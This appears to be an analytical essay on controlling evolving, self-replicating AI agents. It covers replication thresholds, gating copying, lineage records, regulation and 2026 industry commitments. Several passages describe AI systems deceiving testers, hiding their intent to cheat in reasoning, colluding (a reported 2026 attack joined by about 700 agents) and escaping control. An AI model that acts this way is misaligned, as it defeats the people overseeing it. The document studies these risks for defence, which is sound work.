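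Humans may die out even if some AI activity helps them. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity must be helpful for humans to survive. If only 20% is helpful and AI can outgrow humans without human help, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero.

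In the model, an AI population that can't restore itself at all never drives humans to extinction. As people become fewer, they do less repair, so the next shocks shrink the AI population and the pressure on people eases. This supports part of Butler's idea, but it doesn't guarantee people a comfortable life or a large population. Real AI systems might depend on only a few million technicians, which would not protect the other eight billion people.

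This dependence on human repair can also weaken. Lineages may put resources into repairing themselves, or become so numerous that human repairs reach only a small fraction of them. People may also leave it to others to check which AI systems are helpful. Lo and Zhao treat this last habit as an inherited human trait that spreads over generations, which makes it look harder to fix than it is, because a government can tax everyone this year to pay for inspectors. Their model also assumes that selfish AI causes harm, and nobody has measured the model's main quantities, so it is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting what will happen.

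### Merger

Humans and AI could be partners as well as rivals, and partners can evolve into a single organism. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* presents a stark choice between a war over energy and humans turning themselves into immortal machines. Biologists consider more modest kinds of merger.

Müller and colleagues call evolvable AI a possible major transition, by which they mainly mean that a new kind of evolving thing would appear beside humans. According to The Brighter Side of News, they see early signs in the way AI developers pass on changes through adapters and merged models, and in teams of agents that work as units. They acknowledge that open-ended evolution has not arrived, partly because of restrictions on how people deploy AI. Szathmáry fears a transition in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans".

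Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, studies a narrower kind of transition, in which separate organisms combine into a new individual that natural selection acts on as a whole. Complex cells arose this way, when one microbe came to live inside another. Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing interdependence could also combine people and AI into such an individual (*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

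An experiment with bacteria shows why this might save the slower partner. Rainey describes 60 small wells that each started with an equal mix of red and green bacteria. The two kinds differed only in colour and growth rate, with green growing slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers used samples from 30 of the wells to start 60 new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, green had completely displaced red after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mix, both colours survived, because selection among the red-green pairs overrode green's growth advantage.

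For people and AI to evolve as pairs, children would have to inherit their parents' AI. Rainey suggests a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and to pass its contents on to a device for each child. Families would then differ in their combinations of genes and algorithms, and combinations that led to more children would spread. He thinks such a law would be easy to introduce and worries that a government or religious group could use it to control what people inherit.

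There are two difficulties with this. AI companies update their products for all users at once, which would keep erasing the differences between families. Humans also reproduce so slowly that a favourable combination could take thousands of years to spread, and AI could transform the economy many times before then.

Businesses could merge with AI much sooner. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that if a company stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new company would be a descendant that resembled its parent, and markets would select among such companies. These companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions.

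Merging with AI might not leave humans in charge. Complex cells arose from an ancient partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He also describes a worse outcome, in which something that began inside a lineage comes to harm it. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, for example, descend from the cells of one animal and now spread between devils as a parasite.

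Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, is less worried, saying in heise's *Research* that such a change would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions took some autonomy from the parts but produced more complex and stable organisation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) likewise presents the outcome as dependent on whether societies guide the process towards cooperation.

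The stability of a human-AI partnership is a poor measure of how much the people in it would benefit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human and an AI could become one evolutionary individual without becoming one mind. The people would still have their own experiences and wishes, which mitochondria presumably don't, and might strongly object to no longer making the decisions. Mitochondria have done extremely well in numbers, with hundreds or thousands in many human cells. Humanity could also do well by that measure even if people had lost control of almost everything they cared about.

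## Controlling copying and inheritance

Selfish traits can spread only if the agents that have them leave copies. Several proposals therefore try to control copying, regardless of the agents' abilities or goals. If people decide how many copies each agent leaves, and an agent's efforts to spread don't affect that decision, selection can't favour agents that are good at spreading. Boudry agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that much depends on who controls reproduction.

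### The replication threshold

Whether free-living agents multiply depends on how fast they copy themselves and how long each one lasts:

$$R = b \times L$$

Here $b$ is the number of working copies an agent makes per day, $L$ is the average number of days before somebody deletes it, and $R$ is the number of copies it makes in its lifetime. The population grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if $R$ is below 1. Epidemiologists use a similar number to predict whether a disease will spread.

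An agent that makes 0.5 copies a day and survives for three days leaves 1.5 copies, so the population grows. After ten generations, 1,000 such agents would have about 57,700 descendants. If defenders halve the agents' survival time, each leaves 0.75 copies, and only about 56 remain after ten generations. If deletion is random, the first population doubles about every four days and the second halves in about the same time. Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman also expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. Even a slow network of this kind could keep growing if the infected devices infected enough others, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

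Partial measures can together bring $R$ below 1. If one cuts the rate of copying by 30% and another cuts survival time by 30%, $R$ falls from 1.5 to 0.74.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. This seems too strong. Shutting down one server won't end a lineage that runs on hundreds, but every shutdown reduces how long copies survive on average. Defenders would have to keep shutting servers down, though. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries seized servers behind Emotet, a network of hacked computers, and by November its operators were rebuilding it.

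### How good the controls must be

Müller and colleagues want more than a value of $R$ below 1. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say people must keep central control of AI reproduction, and that this control must be "absolute and complete", because anything less favours the AIs that escape it.

Imperfect control can eliminate a population, but the agents keep copying themselves as their numbers fall, and a copy may inherit a change that lets it evade the defenders. Suppose 1,000 agents escape, one copy in 10,000 has such a change, and agents with the change leave 1.5 copies each on average. About two-thirds of the lines that start from a single changed agent still die out by chance. The table gives the chance that at least one line survives.

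| Copies left by each ordinary agent | Copies made before the ordinary agents die out | Chance that a resistant line survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 333 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 19,000 | 47% |

Control that only just works therefore leaves many more chances for evolution than strict control does. Acting early helps as much as acting strictly. If only ten agents have escaped, the chance at 0.75 copies each falls from 10% to 0.1%. The UK AI Security Institute recommends early detection because autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse.

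These figures apply better to blind mutation than to agents that can study why defenders caught their predecessors. If one copy in 100 finds a way round the defences, escape is almost certain at 0.75 copies per agent and still 67% likely at 0.25. Müller and colleagues' demand for near-perfect control is more reasonable for such agents than for ordinary computer worms.

### Hardening cheap devices

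Anthropic wants manufacturers and regulators to make household devices harder to infect. TechRadar lists the measures: automatic updates, longer support, and an end to default passwords. Better passwords reduce the number of copies an agent makes. Internet providers could also reduce the time each copy survives by quarantining customers with infected devices, letting them reach only approved sites and sending their browsers to clean-up instructions. The quarantine idea comes from the response to Mirai, a network of hacked cameras and routers that disrupted much of the internet in 2016.

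Britain has banned universal default passwords on new connected devices since April 2024. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Neither law replaces the insecure devices people already own. Kimwolf, the network of hacked devices, peaked after the British ban began, although most of its victims were outside Britain.

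Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech who studied Mirai, told Bonifacic that AI would change the economics between attackers and defenders more than it would create new kinds of attack. If he is right, hardening computers is worth paying for even if no AI worm appears, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. But hardening would do little against an agent that rents servers instead of breaking into them.

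### Central control of copying

Hardening works against unauthorised copying. Müller and colleagues also propose to "gate replication", so that an AI system can't reproduce without permission. The Brighter Side of News reports that a person would have to approve any action by which a system deploys or hosts itself. The proposals also include licences, staged releases and audits.

If a person had to approve every copy, approval would soon become a formality. A company might start 10,000 instances of an agent in a day to handle its customers. At one minute each, approving them would take about 167 hours, a full working day for about 21 people. A workable approval process would have a person examine each variant once and limit how many copies of it can run. The company's computers could then start and stop copies within that limit, but a changed version would need a new approval.

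Regulators would also need to distinguish the copying a task requires from excess copying. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) proposes an "overuse rate", the share of trials in which an agent creates more replicas than its task requires. If a task needs three replicas and an agent makes five in 30 out of 100 trials, its overuse rate is 30%. Another measure in the paper gives a high score only to a model that both replicates successfully and makes too many copies. Both measure behaviour in a test, so an agent could pass and still behave differently elsewhere.

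The gate can't control open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of published weights, and removing the file from a public site doesn't delete those copies. Removal would hinder a worm that downloads its model onto each new machine, but not one that carries the weights with it. The gate can therefore cover future releases and models whose weights remain private, but most of the replication tests described earlier installed models that are already public.

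Scaffolds are even harder to restrict. The text files that define one agent may take up only 50 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Nobody can monitor every copy of a file that small, so controls would have to act on what the agent needs to run. The model provider can close its account, the hosting company can shut down its server, and banks can block its payments. An agent could respond by switching to another provider, an open-weight model or cryptocurrency. These controls work best if several companies act together.

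Central control also raises the question of who would hold it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that steering evolution away from bad outcomes might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. A body that could stop every unauthorised copy would have to know what was running on nearly every powerful computer in the world. It would also decide who could use AI agents, the most valuable workforce in the economy. People who fear concentrated power have good reason to object to absolute control, even if they accept the evolutionary argument.

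Limiting copying can also move selection to a higher level. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, this happened in major evolutionary transitions, when parts stopped reproducing independently and selection could act on the wholes. Something similar could happen if only companies had the right to copy agents. Agents could no longer compete by copying themselves, but companies that approved new variants quickly might grow faster than cautious ones. Selection would then favour weak approval procedures unless an outsider enforced a standard for approval.

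### Limits on the reproduction of digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined the reproduction of software that might deserve moral consideration, for instance because it can suffer. They pointed out that a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as the human population does in several centuries, and that its collective claim on resources and political influence could soon exceed that of humans.

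Existing rights would be hard to combine with unlimited copying. Suppose a country gives every citizen a vote and a basic income, and grants citizenship to one digital mind and all its copies. If the copies doubled every day and had enough hardware, they would outnumber all humans in 33 days. The country would have to limit copying, divide one vote and one income among all the copies, or give up equal rights. Shulman and Bostrom argue that moral norms and institutions need reform, and that people should plan in advance what kinds of digital minds to create.

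The possibility that AI agents have interests is a reason to limit copying, but it also complicates enforcement. Defenders can delete unauthorised copies like any other malware if the agents have no interests. But deleting a million copies that do have interests might be a serious wrong, so it would be much better to prevent the copying than to delete the copies afterwards.

### Variants as genetic material

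Müller and colleagues also want regulators to treat model variants as genetic material. Under this proposal, people would review adapters and merged models and track where they came from, because these files can pass traits between lineages.

A partial precedent comes from biotechnology, where many companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. A site that hosts AI models could check adapters in a similar way, but it would have less information. Biologists know what some genes do, whereas nobody can reliably tell from the numbers in an adapter how a model will behave with it. Inspecting training data won't always help either, since hidden traits can pass through lists of numbers, but reviewers who knew which model produced the data would at least know where to look for inherited faults.

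In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed an audit based on these ideas, an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks the whole agent system for five properties.

| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system starts new instances of itself |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or adapters persist in later versions |
| Variation | The system rewrites its code, or somebody fine-tunes or merges its model |
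| Selection | Benchmarks, user engagement, profit or evasion affect which versions last |
| Access to the outside world | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or a company's workflows |

They think such assessments are urgent because of systems like Continual Harness, whose agent can revise its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. A test of the original model would miss those changes.

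The assessment covers more than Lewontin's conditions, since an agent that meets them on an isolated computer is less dangerous than one with a bank account. But Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much, and counting the properties isn't enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but researchers ran it in isolation. A system with weaker inheritance and unrestricted internet access might be more dangerous.

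Their conditions for release would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. Agents would run in isolated environments, and an independent party would log their riskiest actions. Developers would specify shutdown tests in advance to check that an agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations.

Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke. A signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing can keep unsigned agents below the replication threshold only if computer owners check signatures. Suppose an unsigned agent leaves an average of 1.5 copies when it can run anywhere. If the owners of 60% of suitable machines refuse unsigned agents, and the agent's copying falls in proportion, it leaves an average of 0.6 copies and its lineage dies out. However, attackers can steal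 signing keys. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, used keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

### Keeping records of a lineage

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. These would cover system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, the models used to assign rewards, and the settings for each deployment. An investigator who found a fault could then trace it to its source and find the other agents that had inherited it.

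*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small system that already does much of this for a model with four billion weights. Each release has a record of its parent, its training data and settings, and its test results. The software can trace any file back to its sources and forward to everything that came from it. A candidate must pass four checks before release, and a check that nobody ran counts as a failure. If a release goes wrong, a command restores the one it was trained from.

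These checks set sensible limits for a single release, such as allowing accuracy on a fixed set of general tasks to fall by no more than two percentage points. But if each release is compared only with the previous one, ten releases could each lose two points, leaving the last one 20 points below the original. Comparing every release with the original as well would prevent this. Restoring an earlier release changes only what that system runs and doesn't delete copies elsewhere.

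*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes ways to measure how a fault moves through a lineage. "Reach" is the number of affected descendants, "depth" is how many generations the effect extends, and "delay" is how long the effect takes to appear. Suppose a faulty adapter affects 12 later agents, up to three generations away, and the problem first appears after five weeks. The reach is 12, the depth is three, and the delay is five weeks, so testing only the first agent for a month would have missed the problem.

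A system can keep good records of agents' ancestry without central control. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes signed lineages in which owners can clone agents, start separate lines from them, or combine parts from two or more parents. Every new agent gets its own identity and list of permissions. A "main" lineage is easier to find but has no authority over its descendants, and each owner decides when to accept its updates. If someone found a dangerous fault in a main lineage, a repair could be published there, but owners of its descendants wouldn't have to install it.

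Lineage records also depend on the honesty of the people who keep them. A criminal can copy an agent's files, discard the record and write a false one. The records are therefore most useful for tracing accidents among responsible developers, who currently produce most of the important variants.

### What companies and governments require

Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' main safety rules, required stronger safeguards for models capable of self-replication. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the categories that trigger safeguards to a list of research areas. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a threshold for models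 that could run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the February 2025 revision dropped it.

The companies kept or added thresholds for related abilities, such as hacking and automated AI research, which may cover many of the same models. But they relaxed their rules on replication itself while models were getting better at it. Setting a threshold in advance can't stop a company from changing its own rule, but it does make gradual relaxation visible, because the company has to change the rule before it can ignore it.

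The EU's AI Act addresses self-replication more directly than most laws, listing models that copy themselves in its introductory text among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's or user's control. Neither law bans self-replication outright. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but their statement has no legal force.

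None of these laws regulates a lineage as a whole. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines come closest, because they treat later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. But anyone else who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on another 10 million uses less than a millionth of the original computing power, and changing the scaffold requires no training. A lineage of agents could therefore change considerably through many small modifications without anyone who made them becoming a provider.

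Rana and Singh similarly criticize the AI Act and the voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. They argue that these rules address matters such as a model's abilities and intended use, but don't identify when a system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

### Containment in biology

Quarantine can stop a population that reproduces quickly. In the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, each patient at first infected about three others. Health authorities isolated patients and traced their contacts, and the outbreak ended within months, with about 8,000 known cases. It helped that people with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill. COVID-19 was much harder to contain because people could spread it before they had symptoms. An AI agent that quietly did useful work while copying itself would be hard to contain for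 the same reason.

Isolation also depends on everyone who has access. In 1957, the geneticist Warwick Kerr was keeping African honeybees in Brazil, in hives with screens too narrow for the queens to pass through. A visiting beekeeper removed the screens, and 26 colonies escaped. Their descendants reached Texas by 1990. In 1995, a virus that Australian scientists were testing on rabbits escaped from a quarantined island, probably carried by flies, and spread across much of the country.

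*Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the April paper, supports running evolving systems only in isolation until people have tested and understood them. It also raises the possibility that a deceptive system might trick its users into releasing it, for example by giving them a convincing reason to remove a barrier.

Biologists have had more success with organisms that can't live without something people supply. In 2015, two research groups altered *E. coli* bacteria so that they needed an amino acid that doesn't exist in nature. Fewer than one cell in 100 billion grew without it. An AI model whose weights run only with a key from its developer would depend on people in a similar way. Agents built on private commercial models already do. People who publish open weights give up this kind of containment, and adding it to later models won't affect those already in circulation.

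Regulators may also relax a rule once enforcing it has become impractical. In 2003, the American company Scotts was growing grass in Oregon that had been genetically engineered to survive a common weedkiller. Researchers found that its pollen had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and the grass established itself outside the test fields. The US Department of Agriculture fined the company $500,000 in 2007. In 2017, the department lifted its restrictions on the grass, which was still growing along irrigation canals in Oregon and Idaho.

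## Changing what competition rewards

Controls on copying limit how many successors an agent can leave. Other proposals instead try to change which agents leave the most. In his Quillette essay, Boudry says that whether evolving AI becomes dangerous depends on selection pressures and control of reproduction. Measures that change selection pressures would shrink or reverse the advantage that weak rules gave agents in the earlier example, leaving developers less to correct.

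Hendrycks sorts such measures into three groups: the objectives that developers give agents, safeguards inside the agents, and institutions that govern how agents deal with each other. He thinks all three would help but none is enough alone.

### Objectives

Developers train an agent by rewarding certain results, and the agent learns to produce whatever earns the reward. Hendrycks tells the story of a government in Delhi that paid a bounty for cobras, which led residents to breed them. An AI in a boat-racing game scored more points by circling past the same three targets than by finishing the race, so it kept circling even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire.

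An objective can also do harm when agents pursue it exactly as intended. Agents that help with everything could leave people unable to manage without them. An AI companion that never gets bored or argues could make human relationships seem too much trouble. Objectives also preserve the values of the people who write them. If developers had built advanced AI in the 1960s, it would have absorbed the prejudices of the time.

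As a partial remedy, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament". Before acting, an agent simulates a debate among delegates for several ethical theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Suppose utilitarians have 40% of the seats, Kantians 30% and virtue ethicists 30%. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with happier AIs, but the other two groups could outvote them. The utilitarians might then drop the plan in return for a promise to make people's lives as good as possible, which the Kantians would not otherwise have pursued. But with 51% of the seats, the utilitarians could pass their plan by simple majority. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who developed the idea in 2021, considered giving each option a chance of winning in proportion to its votes, so that even a majority has a reason to bargain.

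A parliament may improve an agent's decisions, but it doesn't help the agent spread. If the agent turns down profitable work that a rival accepts, the rival will leave more copies. Hendrycks describes an extreme case, fitness convergence, in which agents that can edit their own goals come to value only their own spread, because agents with any other values are outcompeted. His argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Something can spread very well without valuing anything, as wheat does, and where customers pay for good work, an agent that cares only about good work may spread as well as any other.

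### Honesty, conscience and inspection

Rewards and punishments affect only the behaviour that somebody sees. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that people with predatory inclinations usually restrain themselves when they might get caught, and so pass the inclinations on to their children. An agent that could tell when developers were testing it might show the same restraint. Another agent might behave well in tests because it had only slight selfish tendencies, then become more selfish after release as it gained power and found that selfishness worked.

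Developers could instead try to look inside the agent. If they could read its beliefs and make sure it reported them honestly, they could ask what it was planning. Hendrycks replies that evolution would then favour self-deception. An agent that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass any test of honesty. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others.

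Hendrycks supports Trivers's claim with a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. The survey shows that people overrate themselves, but not that they evolved to do so in order to fool others. But the concern about AI doesn't depend on Trivers being right. If developers discard every agent that reports a dangerous plan, the remaining agents will include some with safe plans and some with dangerous plans that they mistakenly believe are safe.

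Hendrycks also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks each action an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Researchers have built simple versions. A conscience would work even when nobody was watching, provided the agent couldn't disable it.

Competition could still weaken an agent's conscience. Suppose an agent considers a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and its conscience classifies 99% of both kinds correctly. It blocks 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99 of every 100 blocked actions are harmless. A company that loses business through these false alarms has a reason to make the conscience less sensitive, especially if its rivals have already done so.

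Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Neural networks may be too complex for people to understand, so Hendrycks suggests training other networks to inspect them. An automated inspector could check far more agents than people can, but developers would need an independent way to find out what it misses.

### Making deception a losing trait

Müller and colleagues want to "reshape selection pressures so that deception and loss of control are disfavored". According to The Brighter Side of News, they would penalize deception through routine testing and give people channels to override an AI system. Rana and Singh agree that such testing is necessary but add that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and spread between deployments. By that reasoning, a developer that catches a deceptive agent should also look for related variants.

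Penalising the deception that testers catch favours the kind they miss, as in the earlier example of weak rules that were hard to detect. Suppose testers delete the deceptive agents they catch before those agents leave any copies, and each deceptive agent they miss leaves 1.2. Honest agents leave one copy each. In each generation, testers catch 40% of clumsy deceivers but only 5% of subtle ones, so clumsy deceivers leave an average of 0.72 copies and subtle ones 1.14. The table starts with 900 honest agents, 99 clumsy deceivers and one subtle one.

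| Generation | Honest | Clumsy deceivers | Subtle deceivers | Agents that fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 98% | Almost none | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 83% | None | 17% | 0.9% |
| 60 | 26% | None | 74% | 3.7% |

For the first 20 generations, the policy looks like a complete success. By generation 60, about as many agents fail the test as at the beginning, but the share of deceptive agents has risen from 10% to 74%. A developer who tracked only the failure rate would not notice this rise in deception.

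Harsher punishment can't solve this, because testers already delete every deceiver they catch. As with weak rules, they would have to catch more than one in six of the subtlest deceivers. Customers could instead check the agents' work more carefully, so that deception brings in less business. If an undetected deceiver left 1.04 copies instead of 1.2, even the 5% detection rate would make subtle deceivers die out.

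A similar problem has appeared in training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. When they penalised reasoning that revealed this intention, the model learned to hide it and went on cheating. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

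Developers can apply this advice more widely by keeping some tests out of training. When an agent fails one, they would look for the cause instead of training the agent until it passes. Refusing to release agents that fail is still selection, but it is much weaker than training against the test thousands of times.

Testing agents in real use would also help. Hendrycks compares deceptive AI to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, which made deception a losing strategy, but by then the company had sold millions of the cars.

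### Agents that restrain other agents

Good objectives for individual agents don't guarantee a good result for a group. Hendrycks calls one version of this goal subordination, in which other goals within a system override the original one. In 2010, one US government agency ran a campaign to persuade Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. If an AI splits a task among other agents, they could similarly work against each other or protect their own positions. Groups can also produce results that no member wants, as when each fisherman catches a little more and the fish run out.

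Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that keeps order by holding a monopoly on force. Many AIs with different goals would agree to act together against any agent that tried to exploit others or seize power. Boehm found a human parallel in groups that band together to stop the strongest individual from dominating them. If the Leviathan worked, an agent that misbehaved would face a coalition of opponents, so misbehaviour would no longer be an advantage.

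This works only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined. If ten agents each control a tenth of the available computing power, a rebel faces opponents with nine times as much as it has. If one agent controls 55%, the other nine can't restrain it. Power among AIs could well be that unequal, since a few companies own most of the largest data centres.

The AIs might also cooperate against people. METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents came from one developer, and closely related models may be particularly poor at policing one another. A Leviathan made up of rival developers' models would be safer, though rivals can also collude.

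Hendrycks therefore wants people to be part of the Leviathan. He compares the partnership to the one between corals and the algae they shelter, which give the corals as much as 90% of the organic material they make. Advanced AIs might need little from people, so he suggests designing them to work properly only if humans are doing well. He expects AIs to evolve out of this dependence eventually but thinks it could help for a while.

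Hendrycks also supports regulation and international agreements. Aviation regulators approve new aircraft before they enter service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. However, many aviation rules were written after crashes, and he wants AI rules in place before a disaster. He adds that AI could support cooperation by improving political forecasts and defences against hacking.

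More controversially, Hendrycks recommends giving AIs no rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. He also recommends not building AIs that can suffer or otherwise deserve rights. The first recommendation depends heavily on the second, because denying rights to such AIs could be a serious injustice, even if developers built them by accident.

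### A single authority

In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom based his argument for a singleton, the single world authority described earlier, on an imagined economy of software minds that compete for resources. Some spend part of their time on things that people value for their own sake, such as art, play, love and conversation. Others only work and multiply. If enjoyment doesn't make a mind more productive, the minds that only work will multiply faster. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is extremely productive but contains nobody who can enjoy it.

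Suppose both kinds of mind start with equal wealth. Those that only work earn 20% a year and reinvest all of it, while the others spend a tenth of their earnings on enjoyment, so their wealth grows by 18% a year. After 100 years, the minds that enjoy life own 16% of all wealth, and after 300 years they own 0.6%. They are still much richer than at the start, so they could live well if property rights held. Bostrom distinguished losing share in this way from disappearing.

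A 10% tax on the earnings of the minds that only work would reduce their growth to 18% and stop the decline. But if only one country introduced the tax, those minds could move elsewhere, or countries without it could outgrow that country. Bostrom concluded that somebody must be able to set the rules everywhere, and must do so before the minds that only work become too powerful to tax. Such a rule-setter, called a singleton, could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI.

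In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom acknowledged that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one could last because it would have no rivals. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government would be unusually stable, since its people and officials would have no freer country to compare it with. If a good authority had a 0.5% chance each year of turning permanently bad, it would have a 39% chance of doing so within a century. With many independent countries, a bad government in one leaves the others free.

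Agreements between independent states have also worked for some global problems. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned gas had risen. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. This weakens the claim that only a single authority could work. But anyone can measure a banned gas in the air, whereas an agent trained in secret may leave no evidence outside the data centre.

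### A game between developers

The reasoning in the earlier example of two rival companies also applies to a safety rule that a whole industry shares. Suppose six companies follow a rule such as keeping a new model inside the company until it passes a month of tests. Each quarter, a company that relaxes the rule slightly gains $3 billion in extra business but costs each of the six companies, itself included, $1 billion in expected accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust.

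| Other developers that relax the rule | Quarterly result for a developer that keeps the rule | Quarterly result for a developer that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | +$2 billion |
| 1 | −$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| 3 | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 5 | −$5 billion | −$3 billion |

Each developer again does better by relaxing the rule, here by $2 billion, whatever the others do. All six therefore relax it, and each loses $3 billion. The table doesn't include the harm to the public. Hendrycks gives a military version, in which leaders accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons because they expect certain defeat without them.

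The companies could instead promise to keep the rule only as long as the others do. A company that cheated would then gain $2 billion a quarter until the others noticed and relaxed the rule too, after which it would lose $3 billion a quarter. Over two years, it would be $19 billion worse off than if it had kept the rule if the others noticed after one quarter, but $6 billion better off if they took six. Such a promise therefore needs fast, reliable checks, but slight changes to a rule are particularly hard to notice from outside.

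### The commitments of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that keeps a rule its competitors don't keep does badly in the game above. But it removes the pledge in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

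Calls for joint restraint followed. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

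Embedded evaluators could catch cheating sooner because they could see a model and its test results before release. They would need the right to publish their findings and protection from being fired for doing so. Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron show why. In 2000, the firm earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it, and it approved accounts that concealed enormous debts.

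On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and one page long. It has four layers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies monitor their models during training and use, partly to prevent unauthorised hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check it independently, and a board committee reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

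Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the game above, the accord could help companies notice when a rival relaxes a rule, but it doesn't change what the rival gains by doing so.

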